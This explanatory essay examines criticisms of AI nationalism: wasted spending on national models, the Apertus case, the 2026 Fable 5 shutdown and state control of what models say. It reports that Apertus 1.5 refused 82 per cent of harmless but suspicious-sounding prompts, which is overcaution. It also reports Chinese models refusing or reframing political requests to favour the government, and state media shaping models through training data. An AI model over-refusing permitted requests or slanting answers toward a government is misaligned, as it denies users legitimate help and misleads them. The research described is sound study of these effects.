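# Criticisms of AI nationalism: wasted spending, state control, fragmentation and safety coordination

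## Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay and the criticisms that followed

AI nationalism is state policy that treats artificial intelligence as a source of national power and favours domestic developers over foreign ones. Governments practise it by paying for a chatbot in the national language, buying chips for a public computing centre, or blocking foreign takeovers of local start-ups. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, named the trend in a June 2018 essay. He predicted the trend and worried about it, but recommended a mild version for Britain.

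Officials and vendors tend to say "sovereign AI" instead, which Fortune (2026) describes as the idea that countries should control the models, computing infrastructure and data they rely on. The phrase is also commercially useful. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, praised Britain's AI researchers but complained that the country had no AI infrastructure of its own. In *Sovereign AI in 2025*, Dale (2025) called the complaint somewhat self-serving, because any such infrastructure would consist largely of Nvidia's chips.

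A national model is a language model that a developer builds or adapts with government backing to serve one country's languages, laws or values. It is usually compared with frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given time. Training and running either kind takes compute, meaning specialised chips and hours of their use. A model stores what it learns in training as a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Anyone can download, run and alter an "open-weight" model, one whose developer has published its parameters. A state that cannot afford to train a model from scratch can fine-tune a foreign open-weight one, which means training it further, for its own language. Much of the debate concerns middle powers, which are countries with substantial resources other than the United States and China, such as Britain, France or South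 Korea.

### The argument of the essay

In *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth expected machine learning to affect every sector and destabilize relations between states in three ways. Commercial uses would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might become the strongest economically. Military uses, in cyberattacks and partly autonomous weapons, might give supremacy to whichever country moved first. More general AI would speed up scientific research, which Hogarth thought might be the most profound source of instability. He gave the example of a state whose lead in AI lets it build the first viable fusion reactor.

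Hogarth then drew an analogy with nuclear technology and oil, which also have both civilian and military uses, and in which governments fairly quickly became the main actors. He expected governments to take the same role in AI and to race one another. He used "arms race" mostly figuratively, to mean a contest in which the value of what a country has depends partly on being ahead of its rivals.

Hogarth had a fair amount of evidence that countries were already competing over AI. China set up a semiconductor fund of 138 billion yuan ($21.9 billion) in 2014 and announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. After AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, South Korea promised $863 million for AI research over five years. In 2018 France began requiring government approval for foreign takeovers of AI companies, and the United States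 blocked a takeover of the chipmaker Qualcomm.

Hogarth next considered what he called domestic champions, companies that lead the world in AI and have their headquarters in a particular country. In 2018 he counted seven, all American or Chinese: Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. They paid little tax at home and less abroad. If automation moved income towards them, other governments would have displaced workers to support and no way to tax those companies. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had predicted that countries in this position would become economic dependents of whichever power supplied their software. Hogarth adopted this prediction and thought the result would be a new kind of colonialism. He argued that fear of this outcome would push governments to protect the AI companies they had.

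Finally, Hogarth argued that all this would make AI advance faster. He cited an estimate that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, about ten times what states were spending. But states can mobilise suddenly. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. If governments came to see AI as they had seen the atomic bomb, total investment might grow ten- to a hundredfold, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability in all areas, would arrive sooner. He conceded that more money does not always produce more progress. He also expected leading laboratories to stop publishing some research for fear of misuse, which would favour the largest players and intensify the rivalry.

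Matt Clifford, a British investor whom Hogarth thanks in the essay, called it superb that same month in *Matt's Thoughts In Between* and picked out the idea of "AI client states" that must align themselves with an AI superpower. Spence (2019), in *The birth of AI nationalism*, thought the prediction was no exaggeration. The rivalry between states did arrive, but the expectation that governments would become the big spenders looks shakier. Amba Kak, summarising the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection by critics of industrial policy for AI, notes that the British government put close to $1.5 billion into compute, while Microsoft pledged nearly double that for its own facilities in the country. Hogarth also predicted that the US government would take no antitrust action against Google and Amazon, to avoid weakening its position against China. That was wrong, at least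 for a time, as Kak describes the Biden administration using its enforcement agencies against the large technology companies.

### Nine policies and one company

Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from most to least common over the previous decade. Governments most often paid for research. They could also shape standards and regulation to suit domestic companies, subsidise venture capital, invest directly in key companies, or become a major customer, as Chinese authorities had for the computer-vision company SenseTime. The next three measures are bans on foreign acquisitions of domestic AI companies, on foreign investment in them, and on their partnerships with foreign companies, and the last is nationalisation. Hogarth expected governments to move towards the bans and nationalisation within a few years.

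Hogarth's test case was DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for £400 million, before the breakthroughs that made it famous. He wrote that Google had been an excellent owner, and that DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars in four years to stay independent, which would have been difficult at the time. He still found it hard to believe that Britain was better off without an independent DeepMind, and asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, or should even now try to reverse it. Neither main party seemed interested. Conservatives cited British Leyland, the carmaker whose failure under state ownership put a generation of politicians off industrial intervention, while Labour wanted to nationalise railways and water. Clifford mildly disagreed about Labour because he had heard that people around its leadership were open to radical ideas in technology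 policy.

The worry about DeepMind has some basis. Matt Davies, who wrote the chapter on Britain for the AI Now Institute, reports that the UK's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent without DeepMind. Britain calls itself third in the world on AI, but it owes much of that standing to an American-owned company. This doesn't show that blocking the sale would have helped. DeepMind cited access to compute as one reason for selling, and an independent DeepMind might have achieved much less without Google's computers.

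### "AI Patriotism"

Hogarth said he did not welcome the nationalism he predicted. He called it "a dangerous path", particularly while international norms are in flux. In the long run, he wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the internet's protocols, under a non-profit organisation whose governance would reflect the interests of all countries and people. He described this as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He saw OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, as a step in that direction, and hoped that laboratories would lead something like the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Clifford pointed out that the Baruch Plan failed.

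Hogarth thought it naive to expect such a body soon, so he proposed an interim approach that drew on George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism and nationalism. Orwell described patriotism as a defensive devotion to one's own place and way of life, with no wish to force it on others. He thought nationalism was inseparable from the desire for power. Hogarth concluded that "a kind of AI Patriotism" would probably be good for smaller countries in the short term. He argued that Britain should invest in its AI companies and protect them, both to secure its own interests and to earn a credible seat when countries settle global questions about AI. In his view, the stronger Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea became, the more likely the world would be to eventually treat AI as a public good.

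The essay is most open to attack here. Orwell's distinction between patriotism and nationalism is about motives, and either motive could lead a government to adopt any of the nine policies. A blocked takeover that London considers defensive may look like protectionism to Washington. Hogarth also did not explain why a government that had spent heavily on a national champion would later hand it to an international body. He might reply that a world with only two AI powers is even less likely to share, which is plausible but is a guess about how states bargain. By his own account, state money speeds up the race, so even a patriotic programme adds a little to the acceleration he feared.

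The proposal also depends on smaller countries being able to compete. Hogarth thought Germany, Singapore, the UK or Canada could in theory compete head to head with the two giants, because the hundreds of millions of dollars that leading companies spent on compute was small next to a government budget. He was judging the models of 2018, and his conclusion should not be applied to today's frontier models. Even by 2023, according to Davies, Britain had only 1.4 per cent of the world's compute and ranked tenth. Hogarth was less definite about talent. He guessed that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of research. He thought Britain and Canada were well placed if progress depended on those people, but that the biggest countries would win if it depended on large numbers of competent engineers.

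### Hogarth since 2018

In April 2023 Hogarth published a second essay, in the *Financial Times*, on what he called "God-like AI". He now feared a technology beyond human control that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. According to Longreads (2023), he urged companies to slow the race to AGI, put more into alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), collaborate, and accept some government oversight. The earlier essay had already called for investment in reducing risks, so the second mainly shifted his emphasis from who owns AI to how fast anyone should build it.

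Two months later the British government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Carter, in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*, said the money was for building "sovereign capabilities" in large models as well as guiding safety work. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first, and safety became the taskforce's focus. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and then, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute, which tests other developers' models rather than building a British rival. Davies has warned that even this testing risks becoming a voluntary service for large companies.

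Hogarth owned shares in AI companies when he took the job. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his shares in the AI developer Anthropic and in two other AI companies within the taskforce's scope, at June 2023 prices so that he would not profit from later events, and arranged to gain nothing from a fourth. The sale cost him a great deal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* story, reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth, still chair, told the newspaper that he believed in getting the technology right and that "the government has a role to play". These remarks are compatible with both of his essays and don't show whether he would still recommend AI Patriotism.

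Hogarth is a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. Dina (2026) reported in November, in *Plural raises €1bn for Europe's defence, energy and AI founders*, that the firm was looking for Europe's first trillion-dollar company. Plural is using private money to pursue something close to the domestic champions he argued for in 2018. This strategy also gives Hogarth a financial interest in European governments favouring European companies.

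### The critics

The AI Now Institute collection shares Hogarth's objection to dependence on a few American companies but rejects his remedy. Kak's summary argues, roughly, that large companies dominate the supply of the compute, data, models and labour needed to build AI, above all compute, so government money ends up with one concentrated industry or another whether it buys chips or rents space in a data centre. France allocated over a billion euros to public supercomputers, yet in February 2024 Microsoft took a minority stake in Mistral, the country's main AI champion. Davies calls Britain's supercomputer plans "a fantasy of independence". He also argues that a decade of arms-race talk led British policy "down a blind alley", with policymakers chasing rankings without asking what the economy needed from AI.

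Some of the collection's examples are more favourable to national projects. India's public computing service is tiny compared with the capacity of the big companies, but it offers start-ups a discount in a market where compute is scarce. Jais, a model from the United Arab Emirates, offers generative AI to 400 million Arabic speakers. Dependence on foreign suppliers also carries risks, which became much clearer in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

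Nathan Benaich, an investor who writes the annual *State of AI Report* that Hogarth used to co-author, accepts both points and objects to sovereignty in name only. In *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, Benaich (2025) criticised the Emirates for spending $20 billion on a "sovereign" project that relied entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. A year later, after the cut-off, he warned in Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* that everyone outside the United States and China rents AI from suppliers who can cut off their access.

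Four criticisms of AI nationalism now matter most, and each is a claim about cause and effect:

- **National models lag and waste public money.** Kak asks whether the money would do more good spent on school lunches or home healthcare, and Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who sits on the board of the infrastructure company Nscale, says in City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’* that nobody sensible would train a large language model in Britain.
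- **Governments gain control over what people are told.** This is state capture of a model, the use of law, money or data to make it serve a government's political interests, and the nearest the AI Now Institute collection comes to it is Jyoti Panday and Mila Samdub's warning that India's state-built data platforms carry costs for citizens' rights, along with Islam Al Khatib's account of Emirati AI policy as a "security regime".
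- **National models divide the information people share.** Kak's summary does not raise information fragmentation, in which AI systems tell people in different countries different things about the same facts, and the criticism is best read as an inference from state control: if many governments shape their own models, the answers will diverge.
- **More developers make safety harder to coordinate.** Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, draws on work by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh to argue that a winner-takes-all contest encourages unsafe development and mutual suspicion; McInerney is writing about rivalry between the United States and China, so the extension to a larger number of national developers needs an argument of its own.

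## Whether national models waste public money

For a national model to be worth the public money spent on it, the government must pay for compute, engineers must use it to train a model, people must use the model, and the public must end up better off than if the money had gone elsewhere. Critics who call the spending wasteful are claiming that one of these steps failed. They usually point out that the model is worse than the American ones, which is nearly always true but concerns only the training step. A weaker model can still be worth its price if it is cheap or does something the stronger ones don't.

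*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. India has the most, with 11, and presented two new models, Sarvam and Param2, at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. About 40 per cent of the model projects train a model from scratch, and all of these models are far behind the frontier. Roughly two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Most of the other model projects fine-tune a foreign model, which is American in three cases out of five, so a good deal of "sovereign" AI is built on models from the foreign suppliers it is supposed to replace.

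The criticism doesn't apply to all 184 projects. Infrastructure such as data centres made up 80 per cent of those launched in the first half of 2026, and a data centre can run anyone's model. An unused data centre would still be a waste, but that is a separate criticism from the one about national models.

### What the money buys

The best-documented case is Apertus, which two Swiss federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers went beyond an open-weight release by also publishing the training data and code. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the public investment at over 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one specialised chip working for one hour) on Alps, a public supercomputer. That total includes research on other models. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues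 (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that the main training run for the larger Apertus model took over 6 million GPU hours and about three months.

Switzerland already owned the machine, so it paid no rent for these hours, but rental prices give an idea of their value. Alps uses Nvidia's GH200 chips, and the nearest chip with a large rental market is the H100. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rents from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. At those rates, ten million hours would cost between about $15 million and $70 million. A careful buyer might pay closer to the lower figure. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 an hour for chips of that generation, though the group includes some cheaper than the H100.

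Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and works at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, has estimated what it would cost to try to reach the frontier instead. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the figure at about $500 billion over four years, which only a coalition of middle powers could raise. More than half of it, $275–300 billion, would go on some 3 million chips and the data centres to hold them. Staff would cost another $65 billion, because researchers would have to give up shares in American laboratories to join. A further $80 billion would go on keeping voters from turning against the project, through measures such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions, which he calls "a package of bribes". The rest would cover buying existing AI companies, renting compute while the data centres are built, energy, and access to American coding agents. Leicht says these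 figures are guesses, meant to be right to within an order of magnitude.

Even at the highest rental price, the Swiss GPU hours cost about one seven-thousandth of Leicht's total. The Swiss figure covers only the compute for a training run and some related research, without salaries, while Leicht's covers a whole programme. A comparison in chips is fairer and no less lopsided. Leicht's 3 million chips, all running at once, would get through 10 million GPU hours in about three hours and twenty minutes, and those chips are also a newer, faster generation. No single middle power is now close to affording what seemed affordable to Hogarth in 2018.

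A model also costs more than its main training run. The project received 9 million GPU hours for its follow-up, Apertus 1.5, but the main logged runs account for only about 2 million of them (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The rest had to cover experiments, later stages of training, evaluation and idle time. Restarts and stalls cut the larger model's effective training speed by around 30 per cent. Public compute has other uses, and for about two weeks another scientific job needed the entire machine. Other researchers could have used some of the project's allocation, which was about a tenth of what all of Alps's GH200 chips could supply in a year of continuous running.

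Still, Apertus was cheap by the standards of industrial policy. Governments that spend more and believe they are catching up risk greater waste. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, describes a country that puts a couple of hundred million into a "frontier" initiative, after which its government tells itself at each new shock that the initiative is working on it. Such projects fail slowly, and meanwhile the government has a reason to protect its investment by burdening foreign rivals with regulation or making its own offices buy the domestic product. The waste then spreads from the AI budget to every firm and ministry stuck with a worse tool. Leicht offers little data for this prediction, though he reports that French civil servants begin meetings by struggling with an official video-call system, then give up and phone each other.

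### Whether a national model knows its country better

Governments often justify these models by saying that a home-grown system will understand the country's language and customs better than an American one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, tested this claim at Seoul National University. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, one for each of six countries. Each language had 100 to 227 questions, many taken from citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams. They asked each question five times and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five home-grown models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Llama3-8B, the small American open-weight model on which the Thai and Nordic models are built.

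| Questions about | Home-grown model | Its score | Llama3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3 | 45.9 | 81.7 |
| France | Mistral-123B (Mistral) | 95.2 | 81.9 | 98.1 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 45.8 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61.4 | 62.4 | 95.1 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on questions about its own country. The last two rows are stronger evidence against national models, because developers fine-tuned Llama for Thai and for the Nordic languages, and the resulting models did no better on these questions than the original Llama. Norway is a slightly unfair test of the Nordic model, which is Swedish, but the Thai result doesn't have this problem.

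HyperClovaX does better when compared with models that Koreans could run themselves, beating the large French and Chinese open-weight models by about 15 points on the Korean questions. Fifteen native speakers, spread over six languages, also graded longer answers without knowing which model had written them. For fit with Korean culture, GPT-4o scored higher on replies to questions (4.8 out of 5 against 4.3), and HyperClovaX scored higher on continuations of a Korean novel (4.7 against 4.3). With so few graders for each language, those gaps don't mean much.

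Fine-tuning for local relevance also appears to have undone some of the safety training that Meta had already paid for. Chae and colleagues tested each model with 750 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama3-8B gave harmful answers 15.6 per cent of the time, and its Thai and Nordic versions did so two to three times as often.

All these models are a couple of years old, and other developers' models have improved too, but the 2026 results for Apertus 1.5 suggest that the pattern has partly held. Xu and colleagues had bilingual speakers rate translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The smaller Apertus scored 77 out of 100, while EuroLLM, a larger European model, scored 3.5 and a French model of similar size scored zero. The raters came from the developers' own circle, but they didn't know which model was which, and bias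 is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. From English into Dutch, EuroLLM scored 85 and Apertus 74. A national model seems to help most with languages that foreign developers have largely neglected, which no longer include Korean or Dutch.

Outside translation, Apertus 1.5 has serious weaknesses. On short factual questions, the larger version answered correctly 23 per cent of the time and made something up 60 per cent of the time. Efforts to make the smaller version safer led it to refuse 82 per cent of prompts in a test of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 4 per cent earlier in its training. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, as Xu and colleagues note, but fewer than 82 per cent do. The researchers also say that fully open models still trail open-weight ones.

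### Who uses Apertus, and for what

The project's leaders deny that they are racing anyone. One of them, Imanol Schlag, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is "trustworthy, transparent AI" for others to build on. By that standard, the project should be judged by how much others use it. A year after the launch, Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, reported four million downloads, at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derived versions, including one from Singapore's national programme. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one engineer can download a model many times, and 70 deployments is a respectable number but not an impressive one. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions about the city, hasn't yet used it for a client. It found that even version 1.5 too often went beyond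 what its sources supported.

Defenders most often cite the canton of Ticino, whose staff translate confidential papers between Italian, German, French and other languages. They may use online services such as DeepL, but must sometimes remove personal details by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes the replacement, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Apertus that runs in the canton's own data centre. About 100 employees were to try it first. In tests by Artificialy, the contractor that built the tool, it scored 94 per cent, against 91.4 per cent for Meta's Llama Scout.

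This case shows, as CNAS argues, that a model behind the frontier can still be useful, but it is weaker evidence that Switzerland needed to train its own. Artificialy compared a fine-tuned Apertus with what appears to be an ordinary Llama. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Apertus had scored 90, slightly below Llama. Artificialy's tool had previously run on Mixtral, a French open-weight model. The confidentiality comes from keeping the hardware on site, which is possible with any downloadable model. Apertus added a documented set of training data, which the canton's officials cared about for ethical reasons, and perhaps a few points of accuracy.

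### Christoph's test

Most arguments about waste are hard to settle because "sovereignty" has no price. In *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, proposes replacing it with something a finance ministry can assess. He borrows from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman the idea that a state has bargaining power when others can't do without something it controls. Christoph proposes that a ministry ask three questions before paying for an AI project: which national objective it serves and by what steps, how much bargaining power it creates and whether the country could use it, and what the same money would do elsewhere.

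Apertus gives Switzerland no leverage, because Switzerland gave it away and has nothing to withhold. Christoph would move it to the research budget, where it might do well. His other example shows that owning something scarce may not be enough either. In 2024 a Japanese state fund paid $6 billion for JSR, which makes the light-sensitive coatings that every advanced chip factory needs. But Japan could already restrict exports of those coatings by law, and had done so against South Korea in 2019, at no public cost. (South Korea responded by finding other suppliers, so using leverage can also weaken it.) Christoph thinks the purchase added little, and by May 2026 the fund was reportedly considering selling JSR.

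The test is good, but Christoph applies it too narrowly. Bargaining power also depends on how much a country would suffer if the other side walked away, and a usable domestic model reduces that suffering even if anyone can download it. This argument is weaker for Apertus because other developers' open-weight models do the same job, often better. Christoph does allow for small, staged bets that a government can close down on a fixed date, and Apertus might qualify, at $15–70 million of compute.

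### The Fable 5 shutdown and the case for a fallback

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions that took Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, offline worldwide until 1 July. According to Leicht, officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the quickest tool available. He thinks they never seriously considered the effect on allies. This was awkward for the sceptics. In *Import Imperatives* Leicht had called a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporter's reputation. That is a good reason to doubt that a government would cut off its allies on purpose, but on his account the June restrictions did so unintentionally.

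Leicht has partly changed his mind. He now says that sceptics, including himself, too readily dismissed the idea of a frontier project outside the United States and China, because if the best systems are decisive and Washington is this erratic, a country either owns one or is at the mercy of those who do. He still doesn't expect anyone to find the $500 billion, and a project on that scale would add another competitor to the AI race. He predicts that governments will go back to negotiating access, without knowing from one day to the next whether they will keep it.

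Leicht argues that a model trailing the frontier by some months is useless if Washington restricts access to the best systems, and unnecessary if it doesn't. That argument would rule out nearly every existing national model. But the June shutdown fits neither case, because it lasted nineteen days and affected only one company's leading model. During an interruption like that, a hospital or tax office needs a second-best system. Leicht himself mentions in passing that people at AI laboratories switched back to Opus, another Anthropic model. Users who don't want to depend on an American company can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which no later order can delete. The shutdown is therefore a strong reason to have a fallback but a much weaker reason to train one with public money.

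The best answer to this is *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by someone who once took the other side as a member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce, which Hogarth chaired, decided that a "BritGPT" was not a good use of taxpayers' money. The essay sets out the strongest case for building one, which is partly that developers may stop releasing good open-weight models. A model downloaded today as a fallback would then slowly become outdated. Alibaba has kept its latest two Qwen models closed, and Meta held back its Muse Spark model partly on safety grounds. Chinese models could also contain hidden behaviour that nobody yet knows how to rule out.

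The essay's main example is Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea should not make steel because it had no ore reserves and little domestic demand, and neighboring Japan was the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank therefore declined a loan to the planned steelworks, POSCO. South Korea built it anyway. By 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world, and by 1985 its costs were below those of Japan's Nippon Steel. According to what economists call the infant-industry argument, a state can sometimes create an advantage by supporting an industry until it can compete.

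One success is too little evidence to judge the odds, and catching up was easier in steel than it is in AI. POSCO was chasing a rival whose methods changed slowly enough to copy. In AI, Leicht points out, the most ambitious middle-power projects promise to match the computing capacity America had last year, while far larger American clusters open this year. The essay seems to allow for this, because it proposes a sensible aim that is much smaller than POSCO's. National laboratories would improve on the best open models and provide an "always-on fallback" rather than try to reach the frontier. This would also strengthen a government's position when it negotiates for American systems.

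The sceptics reply that deals are still cheaper than building at home. Leicht wants governments to negotiate national agreements with several foreign developers, build enough domestic compute to run imported models, and put the most sensitive work in secure data centres. Christoph adds pooled purchasing by groups of small countries, rights to move data and models elsewhere, and source code held by a third party. He says contracts with several vendors let a country switch between them "at a fraction of the cost" of building at home, provided that someone has tested the switch. He gives no figures, but the contracts would surely cost far less than $500 billion.

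Buying access is cheaper, but it leaves a government exposed to a cut-off. Leicht concedes that nobody can stockpile AI services and that no contract fully removes this risk. The US–UK technology agreement, which he thought came closest to the right arrangement, has stalled. CNAS urges Washington to make access more predictable, which is good advice, but other governments can't enforce it. Buying from three American companies gives little protection if one American official can stop all three. To protect itself, a government needs a model it already holds, chips to run it on, and staff who have practised switching to it. That model can usually be an open-weight one from abroad, except perhaps for a language like Romansh.

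## State control of national models and the division of information

A government that keeps its own model as a fallback could also shape what people learn from it. Critics fear that if many states took control of their national models, information would fragment between countries. This would happen only if people also relied on their national model and seldom checked it against another.

### How a government can change a model's answers

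The most obvious way for a state to control models is by law. China's Interim Measures of 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, explain that the rules also cover training data, so developers must in effect remove whatever the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. Before releasing a chatbot, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Party's internet regulator. The filing includes at least 10,000 keywords that trigger an incomplete answer, according to Colville, Yang and colleagues in *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda. A Swedish government agency paid for the report. A committee under the regulator has also published sample test questions,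 including one about controversial public art that it classifies under subversion of state power.

Vietnam's rules have a similar effect. Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates countries' political freedom, found that both governments require chatbots to follow the ruling party's line on sensitive topics, whether a domestic or a foreign firm built them. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, written for Just Security by people who co-wrote the non-profit's annual internet report, describes this finding. It complicates the criticism, because a government with such a law can censor chatbots without a national model. A national model makes the law easier to enforce, since a foreign company can refuse to comply and leave the market, while a domestic one would lose much more by doing so.

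A government can gain influence over AI developers by investing in them or buying from them, without passing a law. Chinese state bodies have invested in several leading developers, including Moonshot AI, and a national AI fund holds 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). Colville and colleagues report that DeepSeek's answers moved closer to official narratives after the Chinese government adopted its models for public services, though the timing alone doesn't show that the adoption caused the change. Democracies can also influence developers through purchasing. A US executive order requires the models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama find its working provisions largely reasonable, but they worry about any pressure on developers to adopt a government's viewpoint.

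A government can also shape a model through its training data, without contacting the developer. Models learn from text that developers collect from the web, and a government can publish a great deal of it for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies of this route, five of them about China.

The researchers collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long matching passages in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.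 Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked only official outlets would miss most of them.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, which suggests that the models had seen the material in training.

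The next study was an experiment in which researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They used scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or general Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model almost 80 per cent of the time answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably to the government than the original did. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but it was weaker. In one example, the original model answered in Chinese that China is an autocracy, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy.

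The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to identical questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for questions unrelated to China. Real users' questions produced a similar result. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, American models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated this comparison with current models and found a correlation of –0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

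Together, the six studies are strong evidence that states can influence models through training data, although a correlation between countries can't establish the cause and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the Llama experiment resembles commercial training. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, and they expect it to be strongest in languages that have little text online and are spoken mainly in one country. Governments often build national models for those languages, so a ministry that supplied the training text could deliberately have a large effect on the model.

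### Refusal and reframing

Developers also train models to decline some requests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether refusals depend on which government is involved. They wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets identical except for the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Moonshot AI's model, Kimi, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities.

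The Chinese models also refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, but only 24 per cent of requests to express support. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship of social media, which found that censors worried more about collective action than about criticism. The gap between countries was smaller for American models, which refused 23 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. The audit can't prove that regulation caused the difference between Chinese and American models, because their training data and their developers' choices also differ.

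Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines reframing, in which a model answers in a way that advances the Chinese government's account instead of refusing, for example by describing tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade". The study ran 21,708 trials on nine small open-weight models that handle both images and text. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9 to 4.6 per cent, while reframed answers rose from 4.8 to 33 per cent.

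The rise is large, but its cause is uncertain because the four models differ in size and design. The measurement is also rough, because AI models judged the answers and human experts who checked a sample often disagreed about what counted as reframing. The AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. Counting only refusals would make Qwen appear to have become freer.

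### Documented and predicted censorship

Most of this evidence comes from China, which has unusually powerful media controls. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) extends the warning to other countries, arguing that government-overseen investment in domestic AI has important implications for free expression where safeguards are lacking. Its best-known cases are mostly predictions, some better supported than others.

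In early 2025 Thailand's state science agency launched Pathumma, a model trained to "understand Thai context and culture". Thailand heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, and an article in Just Security predicts that AI developers who comply with government pressure will build the same restrictions into their models. The prediction is reasonable, but the article cites no test of Pathumma's answers. In June 2025 Russia and Belarus announced a joint plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values", which both governments also cite to justify restricting the internet. The announcement is evidence of what the two governments intend, but it doesn't show what they have built.

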